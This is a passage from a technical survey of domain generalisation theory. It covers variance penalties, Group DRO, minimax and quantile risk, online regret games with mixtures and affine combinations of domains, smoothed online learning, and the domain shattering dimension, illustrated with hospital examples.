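When β = 0, this is the sum of the risks, as in ERM with equally large domains, and a very large β forces the risks to be equal. In the colour example, the variance is 0.0025 for colour and zero for shape, while the sums are 0.30 and 0.50, so V-REx favours shape only if β exceeds 80. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) argued that the penalty lacked a theoretical basis and proposed a slightly different one with a rule for choosing its strength. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) uses extrapolated risks in a related method, invariant risk minimisation, to compensate for a lack of variety among the training domains.

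Both REx and Group DRO can select a poor model when some domains are inherently harder than others. Suppose the scans at hospital A are so blurred that no model can get below a risk of 0.25, while 0.05 is possible at hospital B. One model has risks of 0.25 at A and 0.24 at B, and another has 0.27 and 0.06. Group DRO picks the first because its worst risk is lower, and REx picks it because its risks are nearly equal. But the second model is far better at B and only slightly worse at A. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that REx cannot distinguish a poor fit from unavoidable noise, and it performed badly in their tests with unequal noise.

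*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proposes minimising the worst *excess risk* across domains. A model's excess risk on a domain is its risk minus the lowest risk achievable there. In the hospital example, the worst excess risk is 0.19 for the first model and 0.02 for the second. In an example constructed in the paper, it is 0.21 for Group DRO and 0.03 for the proposed method. The lowest achievable risk is usually unknown, as *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) points out, so the learner has to estimate it for every domain.

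### A bound for domains outside the mixtures

Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*, prove a bound that covers any new domain, including those outside the set of mixtures. They measure how far apart two domains are by how well a classifier can tell their inputs apart. For a class $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers that output 0 or 1, the distance is

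$$d_{\mathcal H}(P,Q) = 2\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\left|\Pr_{x\sim P}[h(x)=1]-\Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)=1]\right|,$$

which is 0 if no classifier in the class can separate the domains at all and 2 if one separates them perfectly. For losses between 0 and 1, the risk on a new domain U satisfies

$$R_U(f) \le \sum_e \pi_e R_e(f) + \gamma + \varepsilon + \text{label mismatch}.$$

The $\pi_e$ are the weights of the mixture closest to U, γ is the distance from U to that mixture, and ε is the largest distance between any two training domains. The last term is zero if all domains label each input the same way.

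Suppose they do, and U is an even mixture of two hospitals where the model's risks are 0.10 and 0.30. Its risk on U is exactly 0.20. But if a classifier in the class can tell the hospitals' scans apart perfectly, ε is 2 and the bound is 2.20, although risk cannot exceed 1. The extra 2 arises because the proof compares U with each training domain separately. Comparing U directly with its closest mixture would give the same bound without ε when the labelling rule is shared.

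Albuquerque and colleagues recommend collecting diverse training domains, since more mixtures make it more likely that one lies close to U. Adding a domain can only reduce γ, but it can also only increase ε, so the bound may get worse as the data become more diverse. Without the ε term, adding domains would not worsen the bound, but computing γ would still require data from the new domain.

Their training method is meant to reduce ε by learning a representation in which classifiers cannot distinguish the training domains. Krueger and colleagues warn that matching representations forces the model to predict each label at the same rate in every domain, which is a mistake if tumours are more common at one hospital than another. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) still uses the same result about distances between mixtures to derive its own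 bound.

### Is the worst case the right target?

Rosenfeld and colleagues consider worst-case analysis unnecessarily pessimistic for most uses, because new domains, such as a hospital with different patients, are not usually chosen to make a model fail. They also criticise evaluations that rely on a single, unusually difficult test domain, and prefer to study a learner that can adapt as further domains arrive.

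*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) keeps the single round but assumes that training and test domains are random draws from the same population of domains. The learner then minimises the risk level that a chosen share of domains, such as 90%, will not exceed. At 100%, this is the worst-case criterion. Suppose one model has a risk of 0.20 at each of 20 hospitals, while another has 0.10 at 19 of them and 0.25 at the last. The worst-case criterion selects the first model, but the 90% criterion selects the second, which also has a much lower average risk, 0.1075.

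The method needs an estimate of how risks vary across domains, including domains worse than any in the training data. Eastwood and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the training risks and acknowledge that different ways of smoothing imply different assumptions about the worst cases. With only five hospitals, a 99% figure would depend mostly on the choice of curve.

The main argument for judging models by their worst case is that some uses are safety-critical, an exception Rosenfeld and colleagues accept. If any risk above 0.22 is dangerous in the 20-hospital example, the second model is unacceptable, however low its average risk, because the harm falls entirely on patients at the last hospital. But this argument holds only if the new domain belongs to the permitted set. Group DRO may be too conservative for the hospitals in its training data and still offer no protection at a hospital whose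 scanner produces images unlike any of theirs.

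## Theory: regret when new domains keep arriving

Many models are used on a series of new domains. For example, a company that sells diagnostic software may add a hospital every month and retrain its model on each hospital's data. The one-round game cannot represent this, because it ends once the adversary picks a test distribution. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore let the game run for T rounds and ask how quickly the learner catches up with the best single model for the whole sequence.

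### The rules of the game

Both players know the E domains, the loss function and the set B of permitted parameter values before the game starts. The loss must be *strongly convex* in the parameters β, which means that it curves upwards everywhere at least as much as some fixed parabola and so has only one minimum. Each round t has three steps:

1. The learner picks parameters $\hat\beta_t$ from B.
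2. The adversary picks a weight $\lambda_{t,e}$ for each domain, with the weights summing to 1.
3. The learner pays the risk of $\hat\beta_t$ on the combined distribution and sees the whole risk function for that round, $f_t(\beta) = \sum_e \lambda_{t,e} R_e(\beta)$.

In the interpolation game the weights are non-negative, so the adversary plays mixtures. In the extrapolation game each weight may fall to −α. The learner's *regret* after T rounds is

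$$\max_{\beta\in B}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\,f_t(\hat\beta_t) - f_t(\beta)\,\right].$$

The β that attains the maximum is the best single model for the sequence, but nobody can identify it until the sequence is over. Regret is *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than T, so that the learner's average loss per round approaches this model's.

The learner does no training before round 1, and the E domains only limit what the adversary can do. If the adversary first played each of them once, the game would represent the usual problem, in which a model has already trained on E domains. The learner also sees each round's risk function exactly, as if every hospital supplied unlimited scans. The results therefore concern how many domains a learner needs to see, not how many examples.

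### Why regret instead of loss?

Suppose there are two domains and a single parameter β between −1 and 2. The risk is β² in the first domain and (β − 1)² in the second, so the best value is 0 in one and 1 in the other. A mixture with weight λ on the second domain has the risk

$$(1-\lambda)\beta^2 + \lambda(\beta-1)^2 = (\beta-\lambda)^2 + \lambda(1-\lambda),$$

which is lowest at β = λ. The worst-case solution for one round is β = ½, where the risk is 0.25 on every mixture.

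If the first domain now arrives 100 times in a row, a learner that stays at ½ has a total loss of 25. One that starts at ½ and moves to 0 after the first round has a total loss of 0.25. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that when the same domain keeps coming back, the learner should expect to see it again and adapt. A learner that minimises only the worst-case loss has no reason to adapt, because each round is then a separate copy of the one-round game. It does have a reason if its total loss is compared with that of a fixed model.

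A sublinear regret guarantee holds for every sequence of domains the adversary can choose. If the domains are random draws from a population, the learner's average loss approaches that of the model with the lowest average risk over the population. If the sequence is so unfavourable that the best single model has to ignore every feature whose meaning changes between domains, the learner's average loss approaches that model's. Rosenfeld and colleagues offer regret as a supplement to the one-round analysis.

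A learner with low regret can still have high loss. If the two domains alternate, the best fixed model is β = ½, which has a loss of 0.25 per round, so a learner with almost no regret has about the same loss. When no single model works well at every hospital, a learner can have sublinear regret and still do badly at all of them.

Rosenfeld and colleagues say the benefits of their framework are readily apparent under gradual shift, but a fixed model is a weak standard of comparison there. Suppose the best parameter moves from 0.01 to 1 in steps of 0.01 over 100 rounds. A learner who always plays the average of the past optima falls further behind each round and is off by 0.5 in the last. Its total loss above each round's minimum is about 8.5, compared with about 8.3 for the best fixed model, so its regret is only 0.13. Copying the previous round's optimum would have reduced that total to 0.01.

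*Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning* (2025) instead uses *dynamic regret*, which compares the learner in each round with the best model for that round. This standard is much harder to meet. According to the paper, any algorithm has some unavoidable regret in a round whose distribution is very different from the earlier ones. In the two-domain example, if a coin toss picks the domain in each round, every learner's loss averages at least 0.25 per round more than that of the best model for each round. Sublinear dynamic regret is therefore impossible unless something limits how much the domains change.

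### Interpolation: regret grows like log t

The simplest strategy is *Follow-The-Leader*, which always plays the parameters with the lowest total loss over the rounds so far:

$$\hat\beta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\beta}\sum_{s=1}^{t} f_s(\beta).$$

Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that this is ERM on all the domains seen so far. Every round gets the same weight, however many scans each hospital supplies.

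In the two-domain example, Follow-The-Leader plays the running mean of the past optima. When a new domain with optimum $\lambda_t$ arrives, the regret grows by exactly

$$\frac{(\lambda_t - m_{t-1})^2}{t},$$

where $m_{t-1}$ is the mean of the previous optima. The learner pays the whole squared distance, but the best fixed model for the longer sequence pays nearly as much, since it moves only 1/t of the way towards the new optimum. An adversary who always plays the domain farther from the running mean makes the two domains alternate. After 100 rounds the learner's regret is then about 1.8. Its average loss is 0.268, compared with 0.25 for the best fixed model.

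The first theorem shows that no strategy can avoid regret of this kind. Write $V_t$ for the regret after t rounds when both sides play as well as possible. Then

$$V_t > \frac{g^2\,\sigma_{\min}}{16\,\sigma_{\max}^2}\,\log t.$$

Here σ_min and σ_max are the smallest and largest curvatures (second derivatives) of the domains' risks across all directions. For each β, the adversary picks the mixture of domains whose risk is steepest there, and g is the smallest such slope over all β. If one model were the best in every domain, all the slopes would be zero there, so g and the bound would be zero. The bound does not depend directly on the number of domains. The adversary can force less regret with twenty hospitals that have nearly the same best model than with two that have very different ones.

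In the proof, the adversary has two possible replies in each round, depending on how far the learner moves from the current leader, the best model for the rounds so far. If the learner moves away, the adversary plays the average of all the previous rounds. This is allowed, because an average of mixtures is a mixture, and its risk is lowest exactly at the leader, so the learner pays for the distance. If the learner stays close, the adversary plays a mixture whose risk has a slope of at least g at the learner's parameters. The best fixed model can then usually shift slightly down this slope, which saves more in the new round than it costs in the old ones. (In the remaining case, the old leader already does sufficiently better than the learner in the new round.) Each round adds at least

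$$\frac{g^2\sigma_{\min}}{16\,t\,\sigma_{\max}^2}$$

to the regret, and the sum of 1/t over the rounds exceeds log t.

An upper bound on ERM's regret was already known from online optimisation:

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_{\min}}\left(G_1^2 + \frac{G_2^2}{2} + \dots + \frac{G_t^2}{t}\right),$$

with $G_s$ for the slope of round s's loss at the learner's parameters. This also grows like log t if the slopes stay bounded. It holds even against an adversary who can play any strongly convex function, so knowing that the adversary can only mix E known domains does not improve the rate. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that ERM is minimax-optimal for interpolation.

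"Optimal" refers only to how fast regret grows. In the two-domain example, both curvatures are 2 and g is 1, a value the adversary can force even when the learner plays β = ½. The lower bound is then (log t)/32, or about 0.14 at t = 100. If the learner starts between 0 and 1, no slope exceeds 2, and the upper bound is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2. The two bounds differ by a factor of 36, and this factor grows with the square of σ_max/σ_min, so it would be a hundred times larger for a ratio of 10. Another method could have much lower regret than ERM without contradicting the theorem, and any method with logarithmic regret is optimal in the same sense.

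A corollary applies the result to a single new domain. After t domains, one more round adds regret of order at least 1/t, and ERM achieves this rate. Rosenfeld and colleagues believe this is the first such bound for one-round domain generalisation. But the bound does not limit the risk on the next domain. Suppose the learner has seen 100 domains, half with optimum 0 and half with optimum 1, so that ERM plays ½. If the next domain has its optimum at 1, the model's risk there is 0.25, although a risk of 0 was achievable. The regret rises by only 0.25/101, or about 0.0025. After ten thousand domains, the rise would be about a hundred times smaller, but the risk on the next domain would still be 0.25.

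### Extrapolation: three negative results

With bounded affine combinations, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. The proof uses two domains with risks

$$R_1(\beta) = \beta^2, \qquad R_2(\beta) = \beta^4 + \frac{1}{2\alpha}\beta^2.$$

For α = 1, the adversary can choose the weights 2 and −1, which give a loss of 1.5β² − β⁴. This is non-negative when β is between −1 and 1 but falls steeply further out, to −10 at β = 2. The adversary sees the learner's β before choosing. If β is strictly between −1 and 1, the adversary uses these weights, and the learner's loss is at least 0. Otherwise, the adversary plays the first domain alone, and the learner's loss is at least 1.

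Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds. If the learner stayed inside the interval in at most 50 of them, its total loss is at least 50, while β = 0 would have had a total loss of zero. If it stayed inside in 51 or more, its total loss is not negative, but β = 2 would have had a loss of −10 in each of those rounds and 4 in each of the others, for a total of −314 or lower. The regret is at least 50 in both cases, and it grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

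This adversary reacts to the learner's actual choice. An *oblivious* adversary must fix the whole sequence before the game begins, which gives a learner who randomises a better chance. Even then, achieving sublinear regret is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a large family of problems that have no known fast algorithm.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this by reduction from the maximum stable set problem, in which the task is to find the largest set of vertices in a graph with no edge between any two of them. Let γ be the size of the largest such set, |V| the number of vertices, and A the matrix with a 1 for each pair of vertices that share an edge and 0 elsewhere. A theorem from 1965 by Motzkin and Straus states that

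$$\frac{1}{\gamma} = \min_{\beta}\; \beta^{\top}(I+A)\beta,$$

where β divides a total weight of 1 among the vertices. In a chain of three vertices, for example, the largest stable set consists of the two ends. Putting half the weight on each end gives ½, while equal weights on all three vertices give 7/9.

The function on the right is generally not convex, so it cannot be the risk of a domain in this game. The proof therefore uses two strongly convex risks,

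$$R_1(\beta) = \frac{\beta^{\top}(|V|I+A)\beta}{1+\alpha}, \qquad R_2(\beta) = \frac{|V|-1}{\alpha}\,\|\beta\|^2.$$

The weights 1 + α and −α cancel the added curvature and leave $\beta^{\top}(I+A)\beta$. The adversary plays this combination in every round. If a polynomial-time learner had sublinear regret, its average loss would come close to 1/γ, which would determine γ to within a factor of 2. No polynomial-time algorithm can approximate γ this closely unless P = NP. The argument requires the average regret to become small within a number of rounds that is polynomial in the size of the graph.

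Rosenfeld and colleagues describe the difference between the two games as an exponential gap in computational complexity, but the reduction proves only that no polynomial-time learner exists if P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Showing that the learner needs exponential time requires a stronger assumption. The difficulty comes from minimising one fixed function with many parameters, built from only two domains. New domains don't cause it, because the distribution never changes after the first round.

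The last theorem shows that, even with unlimited computing time, any learner's worst-case regret against an oblivious adversary is at least of order √T. The proof reduces from prediction with expert advice, where a learner combines the forecasts of several experts and tries to do as well as the best one. Regret in that problem has a known lower bound of order √T. The affine weights again cancel the curvature, leaving a loss that is convex but not strongly convex.

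A simpler case shows where √T comes from. Let three domains have the risks (β² + β)/2, (β² − β)/2 and β² on the interval from −1 to 1. Adding a constant to keep the risks positive would not change the regret. With α = 1, the weights 2, 0 and −1 give the loss β, and the weights 0, 2 and −1 give −β. The adversary chooses between these two losses by tossing a coin for each round in advance. Every learner has an expected loss of zero, because the tosses are unpredictable. But after 100 tosses the numbers of heads and tails differ by about 8 on average, and the best fixed model, at one end of the interval, has a total loss of minus this difference. The expected regret is therefore about 8, and it grows like √T.

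ERM does much worse than √T in this example if the adversary exploits its predictability. Suppose the adversary first plays the loss β/2, using the weights 1.5, 0.5 and −1, and then alternates between −β and β. The sum of past losses alternates between β/2 and −β/2, so Follow-The-Leader switches between −1 and 1 and each time picks the worse of the two for the next loss. Its loss is 1 in every round after the first, and its regret after 100 rounds is at least 99.

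*Follow-The-Perturbed-Leader* avoids this by adding a random linear function of the parameters to the sum before minimising it. If the noise is large compared with the swings in the sum, the choice rarely flips. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Suggala and Netrapalli that this strategy achieves regret of order √T even for non-convex losses. The result assumes an *optimisation oracle*, a routine that finds an approximate minimum, and that routine has to solve the problem that makes the task NP-hard.

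Rosenfeld and colleagues write at one point in the paper that ERM remains minimax-optimal for extrapolation, but the abstract of the published version qualifies this as ERM "possibly with added structured noise". The qualifier matters, because ERM without added noise can fail completely, as it does on the alternating sequence. They also see the theorem as support for the finding by Sagawa and colleagues that strong regularisation matters for group shift. A strong quadratic penalty would stop the jumps in this example, but the connection is loose, because Sagawa and colleagues used regularisation to keep a network from fitting its training data perfectly in a single training run.

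Ignoring constants, log T and √T are 4.6 and 10 after 100 rounds, but 14 and 1,000 after a million. Rosenfeld and colleagues consider this statistical gap fairly small next to the computational one. They add that it might disappear in a game that allows all convex losses, presumably because regret under interpolation would then also grow as √T.

### Negative probabilities

All three proofs subtract one risk from another to remove curvature. A short argument that is not in the paper shows how much depends on this. Suppose that each combination the adversary plays has to be a real distribution Q, with no negative probabilities, and that the loss on every single example has a curvature of at least σ. The curvature of the round's loss is then an average of the curvatures on single examples, with non-negative weights:

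$$\nabla^2 f_t(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q_t}\left[\nabla^2 \ell(\beta,(x,y))\right] \succeq \sigma I.$$

However negative the weights on the domains are, the round's loss is strongly convex again, and ERM's regret grows like log T if the slopes stay bounded. In the earlier example of two overlapping domains, the 70/30 split lies beyond every mixture of the two but is still a real distribution, so the adversary can't make regret grow at a faster rate by playing it.

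If the loss on each example is convex but not strongly convex, the round's loss is still convex, and standard methods such as online gradient descent achieve regret of order √T with little computation. Linear regret and NP-hardness can therefore arise only if some probabilities are negative or the loss on single examples is not convex.

Rosenfeld and colleagues give a regression task that produces the risks in their linear-regret proof. For α = 1, the first domain contains a single example, and the second contains two other examples with probabilities of one third and two thirds. The domains have no example in common, so the weights 2 and −1 give both examples in the second domain a negative probability. An average of squared errors can reach −10 only because of these negative probabilities. One of the examples also has a loss proportional to β⁴, which has no curvature at zero, although the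 game requires a strongly convex loss.

The theorems hold for a game in which the adversary reweights risks, and the reweighted combination need not correspond to a possible domain. They are relevant to methods such as REx that optimise over the same combinations. They provide little evidence that learning from a sequence of real hospitals is computationally harder when some hospitals lie outside the mixtures of the others.

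Rosenfeld and colleagues have doubts about the model for a different reason. ERM is provably optimal in their game but often fails in practice, so real shifts must involve something the game leaves out. They conclude that reweighting may suit problems with known subpopulations but might not be the right way to study extrapolation to new domains in general. They suggest looking for other restrictions on the adversary, and for representations in which the best models for different domains lie closer together, since regret depends on the geometry of the risks.

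### Neural networks

Strong convexity also excludes neural networks. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, changes a network's parameters but not the function it computes. Its loss therefore typically has several equally good minima, whereas a strongly convex loss has only one. The theorems apply to simpler models, such as a linear classifier with a quadratic penalty, or the last layer of a network whose other layers stay fixed.

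When the learner trains a whole network, the guarantee for the interpolation game no longer holds. Following the leader requires finding the best parameters for all past data, which can be NP-hard for neural networks even with a single domain. So for networks, neither interpolation nor extrapolation is easy in the worst case. *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning* avoids assumptions about the shape of the loss by treating the procedure that updates the network as a black box and stating its guarantees in terms of accuracy.

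### Later versions of the game

Work on gradual shift also assumes a sequence of domains, but it bounds the loss on the last domain instead of the total loss. *Algorithms and Theory for Supervised Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) assumes labelled data from every domain, and its bound depends partly on the size of the shift. An earlier bound for unlabelled data grew exponentially with the number of domains. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) also studies the unlabelled case, where the model has to label each new domain itself, and gets a better bound by treating the process as online learning.

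*Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) is the most general later treatment. In each round, the adversary picks a distribution over inputs from a fixed class. The learner receives one input drawn from it, predicts a label of 0 or 1, and then sees the correct label, which the adversary also controls. The loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so convexity plays no role. Blanchard and Kpotufe ask which combinations of model class and distribution class allow sublinear regret.

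Regret depends on how precisely the adversary can choose inputs. Suppose the models are thresholds on the interval [0, 1], which predict 1 up to some point and 0 after it. In each round, an adversary who can choose any input picks the midpoint of the range where the threshold may still lie and gives it the opposite label to the one the learner predicts. After 20 rounds the learner has made 20 mistakes, although some threshold fits all the labels. The remaining range is then about a millionth of the interval, so inputs drawn uniformly from [0, 1] would land there only about once in a million rounds.

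Blanchard and Kpotufe turn this idea into an exact condition. The inputs on which two models differ form their *disagreement region*. The adversary can keep causing errors only by finding a chain of these regions, each with probability at least ε under some permitted distribution. For an oblivious adversary and any model class of finite VC dimension, sublinear regret is possible exactly when the length of such chains is bounded for every ε. (The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the models can label in every possible way.) An adaptive adversary can target smaller parts of the disagreement regions, so the condition for it is more complicated.

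For linear classifiers, including the last layer of a network, the condition is geometric. There must be a base distribution such that any slab between two parallel planes that has a tiny probability under that distribution also has a small probability under every distribution the adversary may use. The condition is the same for oblivious and adaptive adversaries, and one algorithm works without knowing the permitted distributions. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' extrapolation game, by contrast, an adaptive adversary can force linear regret while an oblivious one cannot. Blanchard and Kpotufe's general procedures are not computationally efficient, though they may be for some classes, such as linear classifiers.

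*Smoothed* online learning is the best-studied special case. A distribution is σ-smooth if its density is nowhere more than 1/σ times that of a base distribution. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) proves that for models of VC dimension d, some algorithm has regret of at most about

$$\sqrt{T d \,\ln\!\left(\frac{T}{d\sigma}\right)}$$

plus a smaller term, even if the adversary adapts, and that this is close to the best possible.

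These papers do not discuss mixtures of training domains, but the result covers them. No weight in a mixture exceeds 1, so

$$p^{\lambda} = \sum_e \lambda_e\,p^e \;\le\; \sum_e p^e = E\,\bar p,$$

where $\bar p$ is the plain average of the domains. Every mixture is therefore smooth with σ = 1/E, and the number of domains affects the bound only through a logarithm. Affine combinations fit too, as long as they are real distributions. No weight can then exceed 1 + (E − 1)α, so the density is at most E(1 + (E − 1)α) times the average. In the earlier example of cows photographed on grass or a beach, the weights were 7 and −6, which makes this factor 14 instead of 2. For d = 10 and 10,000 rounds, the main term rises by only about 12%. Going beyond the mixtures thus costs little here as well, once negative probabilities are excluded.

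The bound holds for arbitrary labels, but it only limits how much worse the learner does than the best fixed model. That model may itself be poor if hospitals grade the same tissue by different rules. Smoothness relative to the training domains also excludes any input those domains never produce, such as an image from a new kind of scanner.

ERM does less well in this setting than in the interpolation game. Block, Rakhlin and Shetty (2024), in *On the Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization with Smoothed Data*, assume that one model in the class gives the correct average label for every input throughout the sequence. This rules out concept shift. ERM's total squared error is then at most about

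$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{T\cdot\text{complexity of the class}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, and ERM cannot avoid growth of order √T in the worst case, even without noise. On independent data from one fixed distribution, the total would grow only like log T. For mixtures of 20 domains, 1/σ is 20, so this bound for ERM contains a factor of 20, whereas the bound for the best algorithm depends on the number of domains only through a logarithm.

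That better bound assumes the learner knows the base distribution. For mixtures of the training domains, the learner can sample from it by drawing equally from each domain, but it can't sample from hospitals that have yet to supply data. Block and colleagues note that a logarithmic dependence on σ is impossible when the base distribution is unknown. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (Blanchard, 2024) gave the first algorithm with sublinear regret for arbitrary labels in that case. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) presents the first that is also oracle-efficient, meaning it runs fast given a routine for solving ERM problems.

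All these guarantees average over many rounds, so they offer little assurance to a hospital that will use a model once and send back no data. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) studies that case with an adversary who can choose any new domain. It requires the learner to do nearly as well there as the worst model in its class that has low error on every training domain. This guarantee is strong if all such models do well at the new hospital, but it allows the learner to fail there if any of them fails.

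## Theory: how many training domains are needed

Guaranteeing a model's performance at a single new hospital requires an assumption about how that hospital relates to those in the training data. The most common assumption is that all the hospitals, including the new one, are drawn at random from the same population. Theorists can then ask how many hospitals the training data must include.

### Domains as random draws

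Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, trace this two-step model (draw a domain, then draw examples from it) to work by Baxter in 1997 and 2000. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011), in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, applied it to flow cytometry, which measures properties of individual blood cells. Before a pathologist can diagnose leukaemia, the lymphocytes must be separated from the other cells, usually by drawing boundaries on plots by hand. Each patient's cells follow a somewhat different distribution, so each patient is a domain.

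Formally, the N training domains and the test domain are independent draws from a distribution μ over distributions. The aim is a low average loss on a new draw P:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\ell\big(f(P_X,x),\,y\big)\right].$$

Here P_X is the distribution of the new patient's unlabelled cells. The model may use P_X to shift its decision boundary for each patient, which the usual form of domain generalisation does not allow. Blanchard, Lee and Scott bound the gap between the training loss and this average. One part of the bound shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of domains, and another shrinks as the number of examples per domain grows. More cells from the same ten patients reduce only the second part. Similarly, if a fixed model's risk varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.10, its average over ten training hospitals has a standard error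 of about 0.03, however many scans each hospital supplies.

In their experiment, with 10 training patients and 25 test patients, the method misclassified 2.29% of the test cells, compared with 2.32% for a model trained on the pooled data. This difference is too small to be much evidence that adapting to each patient helps.

### The domain shattering dimension

A low average can hide failures. An average error of 0.25 may mean no errors on three quarters of the domains and nothing but errors on the rest, as Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, point out. They instead fix an acceptable error level τ and require that at most a share γ of new domains exceed it:

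$$\Pr_{D\sim\mathcal P}\left[\mathrm{err}_D(h) > \tau\right] \le \gamma.$$

Eastwood and colleagues' criterion is similar, except that it fixes the share of domains and minimises the error level. Dwork, Hu and Shao also assume that one model in the class has an error below τ by some margin α on every domain. They assume nothing else about how the domains are related.

A model class's VC dimension d (the most inputs that its models can label in every possible way) determines how many examples ordinary learning needs. The *domain shattering dimension* applies the same idea to domains. A model class shatters a set S of domains if, for every subset E of S, it contains a model $h_E$ with

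$$\mathrm{err}_D(h_E) < \tau-\alpha \;\text{ for } D\in E, \qquad \mathrm{err}_D(h_E) > \tau \;\text{ for } D\in S\setminus E.$$

The dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

For example, suppose a blood test gives a level from 0 to 3, and each model diagnoses illness when the level is at or above some cutoff. At both hospital A and hospital B, 60% of patients have level 0 and are healthy. The other 40% at hospital A have level 2 and are ill. At hospital B, 20% have level 1 and are ill, and 20% have level 3 and are healthy.

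| Cutoff | Error at A | Error at B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 (nobody is ill) | 0.40 | 0.20 |

With τ = 0.30 and α = 0.05, an error below 0.25 is good and one above 0.30 is bad. The four cutoffs produce all four combinations of good and bad, so the domain shattering dimension is 2. The VC dimension is 1, because no cutoff labels a lower level ill and a higher level healthy. Data from A alone does not distinguish cutoff 1 from cutoff 2, but cutoff 2 fails at B.

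Cutoffs can shatter more domains only if the margin is smaller. With k domains there are 2^k combinations of good and bad, each of which needs its own cutoff. Going through these cutoffs in order takes 2^k − 1 steps, and at each step at least one domain switches between good and bad. A switch changes the error there by more than α, so more than a share α of that domain's patients must lie between the two cutoffs. Each domain can therefore switch fewer than 1/α times, which gives

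$$2^k - 1 < \frac{k}{\alpha}.$$

This allows at most 7 domains for α = 0.05 and at most 13 for α = 0.001.

Dwork, Hu and Shao prove that the domain shattering dimension of any class of VC dimension d is at most of order d log(1/α), and that some classes reach this order. To prove the upper bound, they take k shattered domains and the 2^k models that shatter them. They choose enough sample points from each domain, of order k²/α² in total, to estimate every model's error accurately. Any two of the models have clearly different errors on some domain, so they must label some sample point differently. A class of VC dimension d can label n points in at most about (en/d)^d ways, which limits k to order d log(1/α).

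The dimension can also be much smaller than this. Suppose the domains fall into m groups, and each model has nearly the same error on every domain in a group. Then no model can be good on one domain and bad on another in the same group, so the dimension is at most m. For instance, if hospitals differ only in which of four scanners they use, the dimension is at most 4, however complex the models are.

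### From seen to unseen domains

The learning method that Dwork, Hu and Shao analyse is *min-max ERM*. It estimates every model's error on each training domain and picks the model whose worst error is lowest, which is also the aim of Group DRO. With n training domains and a domain shattering dimension of G, the share of new domains on which this model's error exceeds τ is, with probability 1 − δ, at most of order

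$$\frac{G\log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here, drawing the training domains at random provides a guarantee beyond their mixtures, which the mixture argument did not give Group DRO. A model that fails at a tenth of all hospitals has a 0.5% chance of doing well at 50 drawn at random. The domain shattering dimension limits how many substantially different models could do well by luck.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, a dimension G of 10 and γ = 0.05 require 200 training domains. The paper's lower bound, G/(16γ), gives 13 for the same values, so the theory leaves a wide range. The lower bound also applies to a slightly stricter error level and may require adding a few domains to the family. Its proof uses a population in which most domains are so easy that every model is right on them, so the learner needs many domains to encounter the rare informative ones. With three training hospitals,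 as in Camelyon17, even a dimension of 1 gives a failure share of about a third, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

Dwork, Hu and Shao acknowledge that the domain shattering dimension is generally hard to compute. The bound of d log(1/α) is little help for large neural networks, because their VC dimension d is typically in the millions or higher and nobody has data from that many hospitals.

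Ordinary ERM can fail by this criterion. Suppose one model has an error of 0.3 on every domain, while another has no errors on half the domains and an error of 0.5 on the rest. ERM picks the second because its average error is lower, at 0.25, but with τ = 0.3 that model fails on half of all new domains. This is consistent with ERM's optimal regret rate in the repeated game, because the second model also does better in that game.

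### Is the next domain a typical draw?

A practitioner cannot use these theorems to check whether the next hospital comes from the same population as the training hospitals. Data often come from research hospitals, which have the money and staff to collect them. If the training set is a random sample of research hospitals, the guarantee covers the next research hospital but not a rural clinic. Testing on held-out hospitals from this sample would not reveal the problem, because they are research hospitals too. Collecting data from more research hospitals would not solve it.

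The guarantee may not protect rural clinics even if they belong to the population. If they make up 5% of it and γ = 0.05, a model can fail at all of them and still satisfy the criterion. The 95% figure applies to a hospital drawn at random, so it may not hold for one already known to be rural.

### When an adversary chooses the domains

In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu drop the assumption of random draws. Their adversary chooses the training domains as well as the new one. They assume only that some model in the class has an error of at most a on every training domain. Each training domain eliminates the models whose error there exceeds a somewhat higher level b. Write $\mathcal S$ for the set of models that survive every training domain. The learner's model $\hat f$ must then satisfy

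$$\mathrm{err}_{D'}(\hat f) \;\le\; \max_{f\in\mathcal S}\,\mathrm{err}_{D'}(f) + \varepsilon \qquad\text{for every new domain } D'.$$

The comparison is with the worst survivor because, without assumptions about the new domain, the training data give no reason to prefer one survivor to another. Every survivor does at least as well as the worst one, so the learner can meet the requirement by finding any survivor.

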